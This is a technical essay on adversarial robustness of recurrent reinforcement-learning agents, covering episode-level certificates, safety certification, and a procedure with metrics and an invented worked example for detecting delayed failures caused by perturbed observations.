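This test improves on per-step checks because the agent keeps whatever memory the attack has given it, so delayed damage lowers the score. But the score doesn't show how much of the loss is delayed. An attacker that perturbs every observation can force a wrong action at any time, so it has little reason to create a false memory early on. These tasks also reward walking and running, which depend on the body's current position and speed, not on a cue that appeared once hundreds of steps earlier.

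Averaging hides rare failures. In HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained LSTM agent's lowest average reward was 2,485, with a standard deviation of 1,488 across 50 episodes and a standard error of about 210. If a delayed effect had cut the reward from 2,485 to zero in one of those episodes, the average would have fallen by only about 50, well within the standard error. The results also leave out the most vulnerable agents, because the researchers trained 21 agents with each method and reported only the one with median robustness, a sensible way to avoid picking a lucky run.

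The adversary's strength is another limit. When the victim had an LSTM, the group gave the learned adversary one too, so that it could use the history of the episode, but did not give it the victim's hidden state. The adversary could in principle learn to infer what the victim had stored, but only by trial and error from the victim's reward.

The detailed results suggest that the learned adversary often fell short of the worst case. An older attack, which chooses each perturbation using an estimate of the value of the agent's current action, did more damage than the learned adversary against 4 of the 12 LSTM agents but only 1 of the 16 feed-forward agents. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. Still, a good score in this test shows only that an agent withstood particular attackers, none of which had access to its memory.

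### Guarantees for a whole episode

Some guarantees don't rely on per-step conditions. Kumar and colleagues argue that a per-step certificate is of little use once it fails at a single step, even an unimportant one, such as when the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle. They instead bound the total reward and let individual actions change.

Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent sees it. The attacker has one budget B for the entire episode, which limits the total change over all steps:

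√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker may spend the budget at any steps it likes and may adapt to everything that has happened so far. Suppose that without an attack the agent reaches some goal, such as winning a point, with probability p. Under attack, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time keeps a guarantee of 74% if B equals σ, 36% if B is twice σ, and 9% if B is three times σ. Applying the formula to every possible level of reward gives a bound on the expected total reward.

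Kumar and colleagues prove that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, and that no adaptive attacker can beat the bound set by one that uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation. The bound is tight because, for some environment and policy, this attack does exactly that much damage. In that worst case, the outcome of the whole episode depends on one number at the first step. An agent that stores a cue at the start and acts on it at the end has much the same structure.

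The bound also covers failures caused by a corrupted hidden state in a recurrent agent, because the proof treats the agent and the environment as a single system whose behaviour at each step may depend on everything that came before. The experiments used DQN and DDPG agents, mostly with several frames of input, so they did not test the bound on an LSTM or GRU.

The guarantee's weakness is that it covers only small perturbations. For a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the format that Kumar and colleagues used for Atari games, changing every pixel of one frame by a single 8-bit level requires a budget of B = 0.33. To keep the guarantee at 74%, σ must also be 0.33, so the agent would have to win 95% of the time with noise in every frame as large as a third of the range from black to white. Replacing one frame with noise that differs from it by 0.4 per pixel would require a budget of about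 34, a hundred times larger. The guarantee can therefore apply to small optimised perturbations, but it is of practically no use for the abnormal frames that produced the longest measured effects.

Long episodes are another problem. Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, and their main Pong experiment ended after one point, which took about 100 steps. The certificates failed to scale possibly because the bound has to allow for a perturbation that spoils every later point, even if no perturbation in Pong has that effect. The bounds were useful for shorter games of Pong and for Cartpole, where the guaranteed reward of the smoothed agents was higher than the reward that undefended agents achieved under an actual attack.

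CROP contains a related bound for an attacker who changes every observation by up to ε. The total change over H steps can reach ε√H, so for 500 steps the bound allows for about 22 times the change that one perturbation could make. The argument treats the return as a single function of all the noise in the episode, so it should also extend to recurrent agents. Wu, Li and colleagues warn that this bound does not hold against an attacker who adapts during the episode. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends reward bounds to other ways of measuring the attack, including the sum of the changes over all steps. It reports the same trade-off, in which more noise improves the guarantee until the noise begins to lower the reward.

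### Certificates for safety

A bound on the average reward can permit an occasional disaster. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, instead certify that an agent never enters an unsafe state, such as a collision, within a fixed number of steps. They compute a provable lower bound on the largest ε at which this holds even if the attacker perturbs every observation.

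Their agent has two parts, one that estimates the true state from an image and one that chooses an action from the estimate. For a given ε, the algorithm first bounds the estimates a perturbed image could produce, then finds every action those estimates could lead to. It simulates the consequences of each action and repeats the procedure. A collision can appear in the simulations many steps after the action that caused it, so the certificate covers delayed failures caused by the environment.

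The certification algorithm of Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik does not cover delays through recurrent memory, because the policy reads only the latest observation. They call an extension to finite histories straightforward, and for a stack of frames it should be, as long as the algorithm keeps the altered frames in the stack. For an LSTM or GRU, the algorithm would have to track a growing set of possible hidden states along every branch. The certificate also covers only a fixed horizon, so a certificate for 50 steps does not rule out a collision at step 60.

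### Finite-memory policies

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does track what the agent has stored, but for a simpler kind of memory, the finite-state controller. Such a controller has a fixed list of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and each observation determines the next node. In the T-maze, two nodes would be enough for the corridor, one to remember "left" and one to remember "right".

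Their method measures how far observation probabilities can deviate from the designer's model before the policy's expected return falls below a chosen threshold. They distinguish two kinds of deviation. A "sticky" deviation depends only on state and action and never changes, like a permanent sensor fault. A "non-sticky" deviation can also depend on the history, so it can exploit the policy's memory.

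Kraske and colleagues prove that they need to consider only the current memory node, not every possible history, which would be infeasible. This works because the controller's later behaviour depends on the past only through that node. They can therefore analyse the environment state and the memory node together, much like the joint state (s, h) of a recurrent agent. The non-sticky problem takes polynomial time, while the sticky one can take exponential time. Their implementations handled problems with tens of thousands of states.

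Suppose the agent's sensor in the T-maze normally reads the cue correctly 99% of the time, and the designer requires a correct turn in at least 95% of episodes. A wrong reading puts the controller in the wrong node, and the analysis traces the effect of that error to the junction. It would show that the probability of a correct reading can drop by at most 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95. A per-step check at the cue would find no problem at any error rate, because the agent walks forward there whatever it reads.

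The result does not transfer directly to attacks on deep recurrent agents. It assumes a limit on how often the sensor gives a wrong reading, not a limit ε on how much an attacker may change an image. The set of observations is finite, and the controller has rules only for observations that the original model allows, so the analysis doesn't cover a frame of noise unlike anything in the model. The guarantee concerns the expected return and allows deviations at every step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single deviation.

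The largest obstacle is the number of memory nodes. The method needs a manageable list of them, but an LSTM stores real numbers. Even if an experimenter rounded each of 64 cells to one of two values, the list would have 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion.

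## How to test an agent for delayed effects

A per-step test misses the failure in the T-maze because it starts every check from the clean memory. To find such failures, a tester has to keep the altered memory and run the agent to the end of the episode.

### The procedure

The test needs a simulator and one trained agent whose weights stay fixed.

1. Run a clean episode from a fixed start with fixed random numbers. At every step, save the complete state of the simulator and the agent, including the hidden state, and record the observation, the action and the action probabilities.
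2. Choose an attacked step t, restore the state saved just before it, and perturb that one observation.
3. From step t+1 on, show the agent true observations and let it act freely until the episode ends. Record the same quantities and the outcome.
4. Repeat for every attacked step, several types of perturbation and many random seeds.

In step 3, the agent's observations depend on where it has moved, so if it turns into the wrong corridor, that corridor is what it sees next. This is the main difference from the replays of Wang and colleagues, in which the agent's choices had no consequences and so could not cause a failure.

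Branching many test runs from one clean run has a precedent in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019), which examines an LSTM that learns, within an episode, which action is correct in each of several situations. At every step, the experimenters copied the network and showed the copies every possible situation to measure what the network had learned so far without disturbing the original run.

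Three controls make the results interpretable. One is a branch with no perturbation, which must reproduce the clean run exactly. Fan and Obst included this check in their memory-erasing experiment. When the puck stayed visible, nothing triggered the erasure, and all 225 episode records matched the originals byte for byte. If a branch fails this check, the tester should discard it before looking at its results. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar rule in their robot experiments and never replaced an excluded pair after seeing what the robot did.

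Another control is random noise of the same size as the optimised perturbation. An attacker with a limit of ε per pixel often changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, whereas uniform noise within that limit changes each pixel by ε/2 on average. A fair baseline therefore changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down at random. To compare several agents, the tester should give them all the same noise, as Fan and Obst did with their noisy puck positions.

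The last control is a perturbation that should have a delayed effect, such as replacing a sign with a genuine one that points the other way. If it has none, either the agent doesn't use the sign or the test is faulty. Zhang and colleagues checked their scoring method on cases with known answers. A controller built to choose the correct tray got a perfect score on all 48 pairs, and a single action reused for both histories scored zero.

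### What to measure

Five measures cover the path from a changed memory to a failed episode:

- Action disagreement at lag k is the share of pairs whose actions differ at step t+k. For continuous actions, the tester can use the average distance between them.
- The first lag is the smallest k at which the actions differ.
- The hidden-state half-life is the number of steps in which the distance d_k halves.
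- Failures within k steps are the share of perturbed runs that have failed by step t+k, minus the same share for the clean runs.
- Return lost is the clean run's total reward from step t onward, minus the perturbed run's.

Late attacks leave few steps to observe. If an attack comes at step 190 of a 200-step episode, its effect at lag 40 cannot be measured, so the tester should leave that pair of runs out of the figures for lag 40. If no effect appears before the episode ends, the tester should record the first lag as "none within 10 steps", not as "never".

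When paired runs use the same random numbers, a moderate change in the policy can leave the sampled action unchanged. If a perturbation lowers the probability of turning left from 90% to 60%, the action changes in only 30% of pairs. The recorded action probabilities show the shift in the other 70%.

The half-life describes memory only until the two runs' actions differ, so the tester should stop the calculation there or continue it on a replay. If the distance grows before it shrinks, the full curve is more informative than the half-life alone.

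A perturbation's effect on failures should be measured as the share of pairs in which only the perturbed run fails, minus the share in which only the clean run fails. This is because a perturbation can change which episodes fail without making failure more likely. If an agent fails in 10% of clean episodes and a perturbation only replaces each random outcome with another, independent one, then only the perturbed run fails in 9% of pairs, and only the clean run fails in another 9%. Reporting the first figure alone would make a harmless perturbation look dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues restored part of a robot's memory after a fault, they reported both the 15 episodes that improved and the one that got worse.

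Return lost should be calculated from undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps after the attack counts for only 37% of its size.

### Why hidden-state distance misleads

Measuring only the distance d_k is not enough, because the maze transplants showed that it is a poor guide to behaviour. Its advantages are that it needs no definition of failure and changes smoothly.

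An agent with two memory units might turn left if the first is positive and right if it is negative. Suppose its clean state is (0.05, 0.4). One perturbation moves the state to (0.05, −0.6), a distance of 1.0, and the agent still turns left. Another moves it to (−0.05, 0.4), a distance of only 0.1, and the agent turns right. The larger change doesn't affect the turn because the policy uses only the first unit, and the smaller change moves that unit across the decision boundary.

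Li and colleagues produced an extreme version of the harmless case while checking another analysis. They generated random hidden states for an untrained network and adjusted each one until the output layer chose a required action. The resulting 10,000 sequences of hidden states produced the same actions as a trained agent at every step but had none of the structure of the trained agent's memory.

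Measuring only the directions the policy reads now would not solve the problem, because the policy may read others later, as the T-maze agent does at the junction. To find out whether a difference matters, the tester has to run the agent forward and compare its actions.

### A worked example

The following task and numbers are invented. A delivery robot drives through a building for 200 steps and passes signs at steps 10, 60, 110 and 160. Each sign is visible for one step and indicates a turn that the robot must make 40 steps later. Without perturbations, the robot always delivers its parcel.

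Attacking each of the 200 steps separately in 20 seeded episodes gives 4,000 paired runs for each type of perturbation. In 80 of these pairs, the perturbed observation shows a sign. The effect at lag 40 can be measured in only 3,200 pairs, because fewer than 40 steps remain after an attack later than step 160. Those 3,200 include all 80 pairs with a perturbed sign.

| Perturbation | Attacked step | Hidden-state distance at lag 20 | Action disagreement at lag 0 | At lag 20 | At lag 40 |
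|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Sign | 0.3 | 1% | 1% | 75% |
| Random noise of the same size | Sign | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Optimised | Any other | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Random noise of the same size | Any other | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Any | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A per-step report would contain only the results for lag 0, where optimised perturbations left the action unchanged in 99% of 4,000 checks, including 79 of the 80 checks on signs. It would omit the wrong turns that the same agent makes after 60 of those 80 perturbations.

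In 59 of the 60 pairs, the turn is the first action that differs, so the error must have reached the turn through memory. Baseline noise of the same size causes a fifteenth as many wrong turns, so the design of the perturbation matters. The noise also leaves a slightly larger difference in the hidden state, so ranking the perturbations by that difference would wrongly place the noise first.

Pooling all attacked steps would hide most of the problem, because action disagreement at lag 40 would then be only 3%. In a real case reported by Zhang and colleagues, a robot policy chose the correct tray 73% of the time on average, but only 11.5% of the time for one of the four trays and between 86.5% and 97.9% for the others.

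At lag 41, the robot is driving straight ahead in the wrong corridor, just as it would have in the right one, so action disagreement drops again even though the delivery has failed. Return lost still measures the damage, which averages 0.75 per perturbed sign if a delivery earns a reward of 1.

### What the test costs

The 200 attacks on an episode can share one clean run, and each perturbed run can start at its attacked step. This takes 4,000 simulator steps for the clean runs and 402,000 for the perturbed runs, about a quarter of the 1.6 million needed to run both members of all 4,000 pairs from the beginning.

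With four types of perturbation and an unperturbed branch at every step, the test takes about 2 million steps. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second would finish in 34 minutes. If the actions are discrete, the tester can save more time by feeding the agent the recorded observations until its action first differs from the one in the clean run, and only then starting the simulator. Pairs whose actions never differ need no simulation.

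Computing the optimised perturbations can easily take more compute than running the perturbed episodes. If each perturbation takes 100 gradient steps, and each gradient step backpropagates through 40 time steps, 4,000 perturbations require 16 million forward and backward passes through the network.

Attacking fewer steps saves computation but can miss important information that appears briefly. In the example, a tester who attacked steps 1, 11, 21 and so on would miss all four signs. A safer approach is to test every step with a perturbation that needs little computation, such as a replacement frame, and to run the slower optimisation only on steps where that perturbation had a delayed effect and on a random sample of the rest.

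### When no failures occur

Suppose a test finds no failures in n independent runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The bound would be 0.075% if the 4,000 runs in the example were independent, but they are not, because they come from only 20 episodes. Suppose that 5% of episodes take place in a dim corridor where any perturbation causes a failure. The overall failure rate is then 5%, nearly 70 times that bound, yet 20 random episodes have a 36% chance of including no dim corridor. For the share of episodes with at least one vulnerable step, n is 20 and the bound is about 14%.

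To claim 0.075%, the tester would need to run 4,000 separate episodes and attack one randomly chosen step in each. That takes about 1.2 million simulator steps, three times as many as the original design. The result would still apply only to the agent tested. To make a claim about LSTM agents in general, the tester would need to test several agents trained from different seeds and account for variation between them.

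Even a correct bound applies only to perturbations drawn in the same way as those in the test. If one random perturbation in 100,000 makes the robot store the wrong direction, a test with 4,000 random trials has a 96% chance of missing it. An attacker who can compute that perturbation can apply it deliberately.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how large this gap can be. They tested simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. With random starting poses, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A search took a median of 33 episodes to find a starting pose that led to a fall.

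The search used data from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. A network learned from those falls to predict which poses were dangerous, and the search tried the poses with the highest predicted risk. It considered only poses that could occur in normal use. An attacker who can also alter observations has more options, so the gap could be wider.

A tester could train a similar predictor to choose which steps to attack and which perturbations to use. The method relies on earlier versions of the agent failing in the same ways as the final one, or nearly so, which is doubtful for delayed effects. A version that had not yet learned to remember signs would make wrong turns whatever the signs showed, so its failures would not reveal which signs are worth attacking.

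Including optimised perturbations makes a negative result stronger but not conclusive, because it shows only that one optimiser found nothing in a certain number of attempts. The gradient can be almost zero even where a large change would permanently switch the memory, as in the one-unit GRU, so the search should also start from large random changes.

### What to do about a positive result

The measurements for each attacked step show at which steps the agent is vulnerable. In the example, the designer could train the robot to read each sign over several frames, so that one altered frame has less influence. A pattern in the failures does not prove its cause, though. If most wrong turns follow signs in one corridor, the cause could be the lighting there or the layout of the turn. The designer would have to change one at a time to find out.

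A designer can also compare what the agent has stored with what it sees later. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) shows that a small network can be trained to read some stored information from an agent's LSTM state. The network estimated physical properties from the state of a policy that controlled a simulated hand. At the start of an episode, its estimates were close to guessing. Its accuracy soon rose to over 80% on whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but reached only 50–60% on the cube's mass.

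If the delivery robot passes a second sign for the same turn, such a network could show whether the stored direction agrees with it. But at 80% accuracy, it would raise a false alarm in about one in five checks. The method also works only for facts that the designer thought to look for, and only if a later observation provides information about them.

The simplest response to a corrupted memory is to reset the hidden state. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* measured the effect of a reset in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The policy took about 5.6 seconds for the first flip and eventually about 4 seconds per flip, as it learned how the cube and the hand behaved. When the researchers erased its memory after the 10th and 30th flips, the next flip took longer, but the policy soon recovered and almost never failed.

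Changing the simulated physics without erasing the memory caused more failures than the reset did. The researchers suggest that the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old physics. This is some evidence that an outdated memory can be worse than an empty one, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

The hand could recover because every movement gave it new information about the cube. The air-hockey teacher got no new information during a blackout. It saved 96% of shots with its memory and 50% without it, so if a corrupted memory always led to a missed shot, resetting the memory after an alarm would help only if at least 48% of alarms were correct.

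Few detectors would meet that standard when corruption is rare. Suppose it affects one episode in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of cases but also raises false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. Only 9% of its alarms would be correct. In episodes with an alarm, the agent would save about 87% of shots if it ignored the alarm and 50% if it reset its memory.

An agent that stores recent hidden states and observations can discard only the flagged observation. When a detector flags the observation at step t, even some steps later, the agent can return to the hidden state from step t−1 and process the later observations again without the flagged one. This preserves the rest of its memory, so a false alarm usually removes only one frame. Rebuilding the memory can't undo movements the agent has already made, and if the altered frame was the only one that showed a cue, the agent still lacks the information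 it needs to choose which way to turn.
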